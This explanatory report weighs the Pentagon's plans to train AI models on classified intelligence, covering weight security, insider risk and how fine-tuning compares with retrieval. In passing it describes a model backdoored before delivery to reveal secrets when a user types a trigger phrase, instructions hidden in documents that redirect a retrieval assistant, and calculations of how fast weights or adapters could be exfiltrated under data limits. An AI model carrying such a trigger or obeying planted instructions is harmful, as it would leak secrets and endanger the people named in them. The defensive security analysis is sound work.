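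Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. The trial is to begin within six months, and if it succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that the rollout was under way. The Pentagon has not said which AI models the system uses.

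Even a low error rate would matter for training. Suppose staff assemble 10,000 reports marked Secret, and one in 1,000 should have been marked Top Secret. About ten Top Secret reports would be used to train a model that everyone believes is Secret. If the errors are independent, the chance that the collection contains no under-marked reports is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Over-marking, by contrast, keeps harmless reports out of a collection whose users could have read them.

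Wrong markings also cause problems in retrieval systems, but the software can apply a corrected marking to the next query. If a model was fine-tuned on wrongly marked documents, engineers would have to retrain it or restrict its users. An agency therefore has good reason to check markings before training, and an accurate tool for this would be valuable.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce classification mistakes, but warned that it could also produce them faster. He also warned that faster declassification could let an adversary piece together secrets from many released documents. A person's mistake usually affects one report, but software that misapplies a rule could mismark every report the rule covers, and all of them might go into the same training collection. If ACME's tools learned from the department's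 past decisions, they could also repeat the over-classification that Feinberg wants to end.

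## Guarding the weights from theft and insiders

Aalok Mehta told O'Donnell that if the Pentagon set the training up properly, there would be very little risk of classified data reaching the internet or the AI company. A proper setup would have to protect the weights from the day the model arrives at the data center until someone destroys the last copy.

### From delivery to disposal

Suppose a company delivers a model to an accredited data center. Engineers train an adapter on 10,000 reports, including the one from Dravik, and analysts use it for a year. To keep the secrets inside, the unit would have to meet all of these conditions:

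| Stage | What must hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The model and its updates enter on inspected disks or through hardware that passes data in one direction only | A technician plugs in a maintenance laptop that has been on the internet |
| Training | The computers have no path to outside networks, and only approved programs can read the weights | A debugging program saves snapshots to a less protected server |
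| Use | Users get answers but never the weights, and a log that administrators can't alter records every access | Nobody reads the log |
| Copies and backups | A register lists every snapshot, backup and compressed version | An old backup stays readable after staff lock the live model |
| Contact with the company | No weights, prompts, error reports or training records go back | An engineer sends the company a training record to get help with a fault |
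| Disposal | Staff erase every copy and destroy the disks | A failed disk goes back to its manufacturer under warranty |

Training records are an easily overlooked source of leaks. When training goes wrong, engineers often look first at the passages with the highest loss, which tend to contain unpredictable names and numbers. A record of those passages could include a person's name or a warehouse's grid reference from the classified data. The company would also have a legitimate reason to want such records, because they would help it improve its next model.

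There is good evidence that the Pentagon can shut a company out of a model once the model is running. When the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, it relied on the idea that the company had back-door access to Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the department later backed away from that idea and that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring system can't block anything. This evidence only concerns models that answer questions, though, and training would probably need more help from people who know the model well.

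In February, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) described a less complete separation, in which the company runs and updates its own safety software on the classified deployment so that it can "independently verify" that the military respects OpenAI's limits. To verify this, someone at OpenAI has to learn something about the prompts or answers. Cleared employees could do this inside the classified network, so no data would need to reach the company's own computers, but some of its staff would know secrets.

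Mehta's judgment therefore seems right about accidents, since a report can't reach the internet by mistake from a network with no path to it. But a company without access to a model after delivery could still have altered it beforehand. The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear roughly this from Anthropic. An isolated network would stop a tampered model from sending secrets out by itself, but the model might still reveal them to a user who typed a particular phrase. Deliberate theft is a separate risk that depends on how well the data center guards the weights.

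### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. They then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
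|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption that protects weights in use |
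| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

The higher levels also require more independent layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the top. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

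The Pentagon already has some of what SL5 requires, including isolated networks and government clearances. But a Top Secret data center would not automatically qualify, because protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information is only one of the many SL5 measures RAND lists. The *SL5 Control Catalog* likewise starts from the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and adds controls.

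*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the most detailed successor to RAND's top level. It is meant to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker who could employ the equivalent of 1,000 specialists for years and spend up to a billion dollars.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft puts the weights in an enclave inside an already isolated network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only tested, digitally signed programs, so an engineer can't write and run new code beside the weights. All outside data stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it for attacks and people have reviewed any doubtful cases. They admit that no existing screening is good enough to catch a sophisticated attacker.

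AI companies appear to be well below this level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading ones at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic calls its weights "highly protected" against organized criminals and corporate spies. That also corresponds to roughly SL3. These are guesses and a company's description of itself, so they are weak evidence.

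Recent events don't suggest that the guesses are too low. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights, however. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

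A company's own security would matter even if the classified weights never left a government building. An adapter is of little use without the model it was trained for. If that model is commercial, a foreign service would have to steal it too, and might find it easier to steal from the company than from the government. If the model is open, a thief could download it and use the stolen adapter at once.

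### How long a theft would take

Weights are large files, and many plans for guarding them rely on that. The time needed to send a file out over a network is

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

At one megabit per second, an illustrative limit on outgoing data, the times are:

| What a thief takes | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A large commercial model | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| A fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights | 14 gigabytes | 31 hours |
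| An adapter for a large model | 200 megabytes | 27 minutes |
| All 10,000 reports as plain text | 60 megabytes | 8 minutes |
| The Dravik report alone | 6 kilobytes | A twentieth of a second |

The first row shows why security experts like limits on outgoing data. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. An attacker can also compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that this could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

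The limits are much less effective for adapters. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and say that operators need other controls if it isn't. Suppose 1,000 analysts each receive 2,000 words of answers a day. That is about 12 megabytes a day, so a 200-megabyte adapter equals about 17 days of ordinary answers. A thief who used a tenth of the daily allowance, to avoid attention, could send the adapter out in about five and a half months.

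*Haiku to Opus* notes that text generally compresses better than weights do, so compressing the answers would let operators set a stricter limit on outgoing data without cutting off users. At one bit per character, the analysts' answers would come to 1.5 megabytes a day. With the limit set at that amount, the same thief would need more than three and a half years to steal the adapter. This assumes that the answers are all text and that the adapter doesn't compress much. The stricter limit still wouldn't prevent the theft of something as small as a name.

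Slowing a thief down also helps only if someone notices the theft in time. *Pentagon, FBI personnel-data breaches raise questions* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a breach of Pentagon personnel data went undetected for months and exposed about three million people. Model weights are a different kind of data, and the Pentagon may monitor its classified networks more closely. But if detection took months there too, even the 93-day theft could go unnoticed until it was complete.

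Separate adapters are the easiest way to respect need-to-know and mark weights correctly, but they put the secrets in a file small enough to steal quickly. Fine-tuning all the weights spreads the same secrets through a much larger file. Even so, a thief inside the network who could reach the original reports would probably take those instead, since they are smaller than the adapter and much easier to read.

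### Engineers, administrators and analysts

All of these times are for transfers over a network. Someone who can carry a memory stick out of the building doesn't need the network, so the people with access matter as much to security as the network does.

An AI company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Each employee who sees classified information also needs a personal clearance and a need to know that information. Federal rules for contractors that hold classified information (32 CFR Part 117) require each company to run an insider threat program under a named senior official and to report any loss of classified information.

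Government agencies that handle secrets must run similar programs. The federal guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce calls for monitoring employees' activity on government-owned classified computers and combining those records with personnel files, because some insiders show signs of resentment or conflict at work before they commit a crime.

Using several suppliers involves more outsiders. Vincent reports that Maven's users had tried both ChatGPT and Grok by September. If the Pentagon trained both models, it might need cleared engineers from both companies. In March, OpenAI said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. Unless later contracts changed that, OpenAI's engineers would need such an agreement before they could help the NSA train a model on its intercepts.

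RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better software can help by letting engineers train or test a model without being able to copy it. The SL5 draft requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is in the protected area, and an escort for anyone without authorization.

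A theft from the CIA shows what can happen without such controls. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied a collection of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network. The agency learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017, according to the CIA's own review. The review put the amount taken at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and even the lower figure is 900 times the size of the adapter. It blamed shared administrator passwords, poor control of removable disks and a lack of monitoring.

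One case can't show how often such thefts happen, and security on this network was unusually lax. But the thief had a clearance, worked inside an isolated network and took a backup copy, so neither safeguard would have been enough. Strict control of copies and a log that someone reads would have helped more.

Most people who use a military model will never have access to its weights, but they can still leak what they learn from its answers. An analyst can memorize a name or write it on paper, and limits on copying the weights don't prevent that. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the five levels to trade secrets about how to build models, describes the same problem. Such knowledge is compact enough to leak in a conversation, and experts thought every class of attacker, from amateurs to major powers, could exploit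 weaknesses in personnel and procedures. The report mainly recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. For a military model, that would mean limiting what each user can ask about, as well as who can access the files.

### Models near the front

A unit in the field may lose its connection to a data center, so it has a good reason to run a model on its own equipment. OpenAI's February agreement prevents this by limiting its models to the cloud. The company says the limit is meant to keep the models out of autonomous weapons, but it also keeps the weights off equipment that an enemy could capture. No comparable rule stops the Pentagon from putting an open model on a server in a vehicle.

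Encryption can protect the weights on a captured server that is switched off, unless the enemy also gets the key. A running server is harder to protect because its chips must process unencrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect them against physical attacks. Their draft calls for chips that detect tampering and may erase sensitive data in response, but such features take years to develop.

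Losing a document store would be no better for secrecy than losing a fine-tuned model, because the enemy could read the files, but the unit's commander would know exactly which documents were lost. If the unit lost a model, it would be safest to assume that the enemy could recover anything in the training collection. A field unit could limit the damage by carrying an adapter trained only on information that will soon be outdated, such as last week's positions of enemy trucks, and leaving reports about human sources at headquarters.

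### Vendors' claims and accreditation

Companies are now competing to supply the classified computing that training would need. In June 2026, Amazon launched a Secret Cloud for contractors' classified work and announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026).

A month later CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest AI companies, announced a collaboration with the defense contractor Leidos. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave will put its AI platform inside sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms where agencies store and analyze compartmented intelligence. Leidos will handle accreditation and security design, which a commercial cloud company can't do alone. The announcement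 describes the companies' plans and doesn't show that the government has approved a working system.

Vendors' announcements can also blur the differences between several kinds of approval. A facility clearance covers a company, a personal clearance covers an employee, SCIF accreditation covers a room, and an Impact Level 6 or 7 authorization covers a cloud service. Having one doesn't imply having the others. The California court's order, for instance, records Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, but the cloud authorization it lists for Claude covered only Impact Levels 4 and 5, which don't include classified data.

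A buyer would need to ask which approvals the specific service has, who granted them and whether they cover training the model as well as using it to answer questions. An accredited room has suitable walls, locks and alarms, but its accreditation does not cover how the operator tracks snapshots of an adapter or what its engineers send back when a training run fails. NIST, the federal standards agency, is still developing security controls that would specifically cover training data and model weights.

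## What training adds over retrieval, and what it exposes

The Pentagon would have to spend money and time guarding a model trained on classified intelligence, and it would have to limit who could use the model. Retrieval avoids many of these burdens, so the case for training depends on how much better a trained model would do the military's work.

### The expected gain

The defense official who described the plan to O'Donnell expected training on classified data to make models more accurate and effective at certain tasks. Aalok Mehta, who warned O'Donnell about leaks, said training might teach a model to notice subtle clues in an image, as an analyst does, and to connect new information with its historical context.

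Both examples involve knowledge that is hard to put in a prompt. An analyst who has studied thousands of pictures of missile units may recognize one by the tracks its trucks leave but be unable to write down a rule. Historical context is hard to retrieve because retrieval software finds an old report only if it resembles the question. If trucks left Dravik a week before each of three past missile tests, a trained model might connect a new departure with those tests even if the analyst asked only about traffic.

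In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed among America's main advantages in AI its "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations", which he said no other military could replicate. He told the services to deliver catalogs of their data, at every classification level, within 30 days. The same requirement covered intelligence data. Anyone who refused a data request from the Pentagon's AI office had seven days to justify the refusal.

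The public text of the memo does not mention training models on classified data. Hegseth wrote of "exploitation", which could equally mean retrieval or ordinary analysis. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the goal as making data centrally available for AI training and analysis. The memo also has a classified annex, which may be more specific.

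Hegseth's memo also orders that the military have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which makes training less attractive. Each replacement for a fine-tuned model would need its own training run and tests for accuracy and leakage. If a supplier released a model every three months and this work took six weeks, then for about half the time users would have to choose between the newest model and an older one trained on their data.

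### Skills and changing facts

Training is better suited to teaching a skill than to storing facts that change. Reading radar images is one such skill. A radar satellite builds a picture from the echoes of radio pulses it sends out, so metal corners look bright, calm water looks black and tall buildings seem to lean toward the satellite. A model that learned mainly from ordinary photographs may misread such a picture, and a written explanation would probably help less than thousands of labeled examples. The way radar works also doesn't change from week to week.

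The position of a missile unit can change too often for training to keep up. Suppose the launchers at Dravik move every three days, and engineers retrain an adapter once a month. The position in the weights would be right for at most three days in thirty, and the model would state it just as fluently when it was wrong. A retrieval system would need only the latest report.

The most detailed public test of training a model on military text comes from South Korea. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) worked with the defense company Hanwha Systems to train an open model with 8 billion weights. They trained it first on about 107 million tokens of public American military and government documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers based on doctrine and defense news. The model's score on 973 multiple-choice questions rose from 72.0 to 86.0 percent. Training on the documents alone raised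 it to 78.5 percent, and training on the questions and answers alone raised it to 80.3 percent.

Park and colleagues kept the passages that the test questions were based on out of the training data, so the model could not have memorized them, though other documents may have contained some of the same facts. Most of the model's gain probably came from a better general grasp of military language and procedure. This is encouraging for the Pentagon, which may want the same benefit from classified material without needing the model to remember any particular report.

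*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar success with an open model of 20 billion weights. The researchers trained it on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, then compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. It did better than GPT-5 in three of the twelve comparisons, tied in seven and did worse in two.

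The ties are weak evidence of equal ability because some of the tests were short. On 142 questions about cyber operations, the trained model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, yet the result counted as a tie. The company that makes the model also wrote the tests and keeps them private, though it offers to let US military staff and civil servants audit them. In France, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained background knowledge and skill at defense tasks after training on defense material.

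### Experiments that compare training with retrieval

Tests on military material mostly compare one model with another, so the best comparisons between training and retrieval come from other fields. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested a general model with 4 billion weights and a version of it trained on medical material. Each model answered 1,273 medical licensing questions with and without passages retrieved from a medical collection.

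*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used a language model to generate a large amount of new text about a small collection of documents, then trained a model with 8 billion weights on that text. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), Cho, Jeon and Choo trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-weight model on questions about each of 20 research papers, then tested each copy without access to its paper. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

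| Test | No training, no documents | Documents in the prompt | Best trained model, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam (Buskila) | 46.4% | 47.3% | 53.3% |
| Small document collection (*Continually self-improving AI*) | 39.5% | At most about 60% | 56.2% |
| Single research papers (Cho and colleagues) | 0.148 | 0.764 | 0.558 |

(The 60 percent follows from the paper's statement that training achieved more than 80 percent of retrieval's improvement.)

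Training did better than retrieval on the medical exam, probably because the questions require a doctor's reasoning more than a particular fact. The retrieval system was also at a disadvantage because its passages explained the answers to a different exam. In the other two tests, the answers were in the documents, and models that could read the documents did better. Cho and colleagues' best trained model closed about two-thirds of the gap between answering without a paper and answering with it in the prompt. It was trained on one paper at a time, with ten passes over the training questions, which is much easier than learning ten thousand reports at once.

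Combining training with retrieval gave mixed results. Buskila's trained model scored 53.3 percent without retrieval and 51.4 percent with it, a difference that could be chance. In *Continually self-improving AI*, training and retrieval complemented each other. Both experiments used small models, and Buskila notes that larger ones may benefit more from retrieval.

Simply training on the text of documents works much less well. *KItCAT* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on technical manuals, descriptions of invented companies and obscure Wikipedia facts. This raised its average accuracy only from 13.8 to 17.6 percent, and an improved method reached 23.0 percent.

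A model may also store a fact that users can't easily get at. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a test in which a model trained for 20 passes on 30 facts recalled all of them when the question used the wording of the training text, but only half when the wording changed. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) treats learning a fact and recalling it as separate abilities, and finds that the form of the training affects later recall. A Pentagon analyst who phrased a question differently from the report could therefore get a wrong answer, while someone who knew the report's wording could still extract the secret.

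The usual remedy is to have another model rewrite each document in many ways. In one experiment, *SPA* (2026) used about 120 million tokens of generated text, 4,000 times the length of the originals, to teach a model 200 short passages. At that ratio, someone would have to guard about 6 million tokens of text generated from the Dravik report.

Rewriting also makes leaks more likely, since at high repetition counts the reworded biographies in *Hubble* were easier to query by name than exact copies. When training is meant to store facts, its benefit and its risk are hard to separate, because if an analyst can get the engineer's name by asking an ordinary question, anyone else with access to the same weights can too.

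Teaching a skill leaves more room to limit what the model stores. Cho and colleagues planted random codes in a document and gave it to a "teacher" copy of a model, which then trained a "student" copy that could not see the document. When the student learned from the teacher's answers, it recalled nearly all the codes, even long ones. With on-policy distillation, a method often used to transfer behavior, it learned much less. In this method, the student writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's score is

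*p* · [ln(*p*/*q*) − K]

where *p* is the student's probability for the word, *q* is the teacher's, and K is the average of ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible words, weighted by the student's probabilities. Because *p* multiplies everything else, the student gets little push toward a word it considers unlikely. Suppose it gives "14" a probability of 0.001, the teacher gives it 0.99, and the two agree on the relative odds of all other words. The push toward "14" is then about 1 percent as strong as it would be if the student were learning from the teacher's answers.

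This might let engineers teach a model how to write an assessment while storing fewer of the names in it. It fits Tan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets they planted. But Cho and colleagues regard the weak push as a defect to fix, and did not test it as a protection. On the research papers, on-policy distillation still raised the score from 0.148 to 0.390, so the student learned some of the papers' contents.

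Training can also damage a model's existing abilities. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, trained small models to answer questions about document collections without retrieval. Ordinary fine-tuning often made the models worse at following instructions and lowered their scores on general tests. With the paper's staged method, which ends by blending the trained weights with the original ones, the models scored an average of 12.1 percentage points higher on the general tests than after ordinary fine-tuning. One model's accuracy on questions about the documents was 50.5 percent with the staged method, compared with 42.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Anyone who trains a military model would therefore have to test it again on ordinary work, such as summarizing a long report.

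### Stronger models and longer prompts

General models have improved so much that specialist training often adds less than switching to a newer model would. On the test by Park and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 92.2 percent without their training, while their trained model scored 86.0 percent. GPT-5's score may be slightly too high, because the researchers used GPT-5 to select the test questions. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models have since surpassed it.

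The small trained model did beat an untrained one with 30 billion weights, which scored 78.1 percent. This supports training where the strongest models can't run. FitzGerald and colleagues designed their model for military units that may lose their connection to a data center. But O'Donnell described military versions of leading companies' models, and the public tests don't show how much those would gain from training. They would have less room to improve on a test like this one, since GPT-5 already answered 92.2 percent of the questions correctly.

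Longer prompts have also narrowed the gap. Several commercial models accept about a million tokens, enough for some 670 reports as long as the one from Dravik, which might be everything an agency has on one port. An archive of 10,000 such reports would be about 15 million tokens, so retrieval software would still have to choose among them, or the model would have to search the archive several times.

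When the relevant text fits in the prompt, a model usually uses it better than text it was trained on. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* tested this on 20 books with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When the model could see only the last 2,000 tokens of a book, its accuracy fell, and briefly training it on the whole book recovered none of the loss. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models the same information in a prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that they generally drew conclusions more flexibly from the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also spelled out inferences. For intelligence files, the training data would then have to include the sensitive conclusions as well as the facts.

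Connecting a model to the software people use would fix some of the Pentagon's problems with AI without training the model on any secrets. In September an anonymous US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or use the model in an email inbox. The time comparison is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform.

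### Retrieval's protections and its leaks

Retrieval checks permissions at every question and also makes deletion practical. Staff can check each place that held a copy of the Dravik report, but nobody can inspect a model's weights for traces of it. Feldman also considers retrieval legally safer.

A retrieval system can also cite its sources. Even the trained model from FitzGerald and colleagues comes with retrieval software that links answers to passages. An analyst who reads that the launchers are in Warehouse 14 can open the cited report and check its date, markings and whether it gives that number.

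Retrieval puts the exact words of a secret into the prompt, so a single mistake can release all of it. If a clerk mistakenly gave the Iraq analysts access to the Dravik report, the first relevant question could return the full paragraph about the engineer's phone. A model trained once on the same report might retain little of it. The mistake would therefore do more immediate damage under retrieval, but an administrator could correct the permission within minutes and see in the log who had read the paragraph.

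Such mistakes seem likely because the software can only enforce the markings it receives. DefenseScoop reports that the memo that launched the Pentagon's classification pilot in October blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. Instructions hidden in a document are another danger, as in Bhatt and colleagues' example of the email assistant.

The system also creates extra copies of what it reads. German warns that a commercial chatbot's provider might use uploaded files for later training, or keep them in a temporary cache that its staff could see. The index needs the same protection as the files, because software can often reconstruct a short passage from its embedding.

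According to German, secure government systems often erase questions and answers when a session ends. This leaves less for a thief to find, but it destroys the record a security officer would need after a spillage. A safer arrangement would keep the logs at the same classification level as the documents and let very few people read them.

Emily Harding, who now researches defense technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described a "Catch-22" in choosing between a model that contains too much information and one that can't perform its task. German reports that she expects millions of businesspeople to face the same problem with less at stake.

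Retrieval lets the agency give each analyst's model different documents, which eases the dilemma but does not remove it. If an analyst who covers Iraq can't open reports on Chinese missiles, the model can't reveal them, but it also can't match a missile in Iraq to a Chinese design. Human analysts have always worked under that limit, and agencies accept that secrecy will cause them to miss some connections.

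Retrieval is also already widely used. German reports that 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribe to Ask Sage, which lets commercial models answer from restricted files without being trained on them. Those subscriptions show demand for retrieval but don't establish that it is secure, and several of the people who praise it in the article also sell it.

### Earlier military models

The oldest precedent is image recognition. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, and contractors trained its models on labeled military footage. The main benefit was speed. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, or about 30 percent in snow. Training on military footage did not by itself make Maven as accurate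 as a trained soldier, though newer models may well do better.

These image models also reveal less to their users than a language model would, because a program that draws a box around an object and labels it "tank" can't reproduce the caption of a training image. Someone who had the weights could still learn which kinds of equipment the military had pictures of, and might be able to tell whether a particular image was in the training set. No such leak seems to be public, but few outsiders have had a chance to look for one.

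Defense Llama, which Scale AI announced in November 2024, is a closer precedent because it is a language model. It shows that a contractor can fine-tune an open model for use in protected government systems. There seems to be no public test comparing it with the original Llama connected to the same manuals, so the benefit of its fine-tuning over retrieval is unknown. Defense Llama also provides little evidence about the risk of leakage, since a model that recited a field manual would do little harm.

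The closest precedent for the Pentagon's plan is Israeli. In March 2025 The Guardian and the magazine +972 reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had trained a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The unit wanted a tool like ChatGPT that could answer questions about people under surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had started using it.

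The project had a strong argument for training, because a model can't learn a dialect by looking things up in a document store. Most written Arabic online differs from what people speak on the phone, and few transcripts of private calls are public, so an agency that wants a model to understand spoken dialects may have no better source than its own intercepts.

Answering questions about individuals is a different task, and retrieval could do it from the same files with the original call attached. Unit 8200 has published no accuracy figures or memorization tests, so the project is evidence that an agency is interested in such a model, but not that the model works. If such a model confused two callers with similar names, its answer could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and an officer reading that answer would have no recording to check.

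### A task for each method

Two invented tasks show how accuracy, the number of users and the harm from a leak can lead to different choices. In one, a model looks for camouflaged launchers in radar images. In the other, officers ask where the coastal launchers are today. The percentages are also invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiments on skills and facts.

| | Finding launchers in radar images | Locating the launchers today |
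|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with retrieval | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy after training | 80% | 50% |
| Users | 30 image analysts, all cleared for every training image | 3,000 officers with different permissions |
| Harm if a secret escapes | An enemy learns what American radar can see and changes its camouflage | An enemy finds and arrests the port engineer |

Training is the wrong choice for the location question even if the model never leaks anything, because it makes the answers worse. The large number of users and the danger to the engineer further strengthen the case for retrieval.

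A model trained on the radar images would find 20 more of every 100 launchers. Bhatt and colleagues' strict rule is easy to follow here, since all 30 analysts are allowed to see every training image. The model could still help them infer something more sensitive than any single image, but the main danger is theft of the weights. Officers elsewhere could receive the launcher locations without access to the model.

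The decision could change with the next commercial release. If a new general model found 78 percent of the launchers without special training, the two points added by training might not justify guarding a classified adapter. If the gain from training persisted, the military could still use a trained model to read the images and retrieval to supply the latest reports about the port.

### What the unclassified test could show

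The Pentagon's planned test on commercial satellite images suits a task like the radar one. To be useful, it would have to compare the trained model with the newest untrained model, with and without retrieval, as Buskila did for medicine. Comparing the trained model only with its own earlier version could make training appear responsible for an improvement that the next release would bring anyway. The test could also measure how many labeled images the model needs, whether it loses other skills and how long engineers take to repeat the work on a new model.

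The contracts that The Intercept obtained let the companies receive benchmark datasets, so the Pentagon would have to make sure the companies didn't train on the test images. If a company did, a high score would show only that the model had been trained on the answers.

The images in the performance test the official described could also be used to test leakage safely. Engineers could add invented secrets, such as random grid references, to the captions, vary how often each one appears, and have a separate team try to extract them. Successful extraction would endanger nobody and would show the Pentagon how much its own training method makes a model memorize. A high accuracy score alone would not show whether the model leaks.

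Even a careful test on commercial satellite images would leave much unknown about the gains from training on classified ones. If a commercial model saw similar images in its original training, the test would understate what it could gain from unfamiliar classified images. Classified images may also come from different sensors, so a gain on commercial images might not carry over.

The main limitation of the test on satellite images is that it could not show how strongly a model would connect forty differently worded reports about one man at a port, or what a rival security service with a list of the port's employees could learn from the model. A good score on ships and runways would support training on classified images, but it would be a poor reason to train on reports from human sources.
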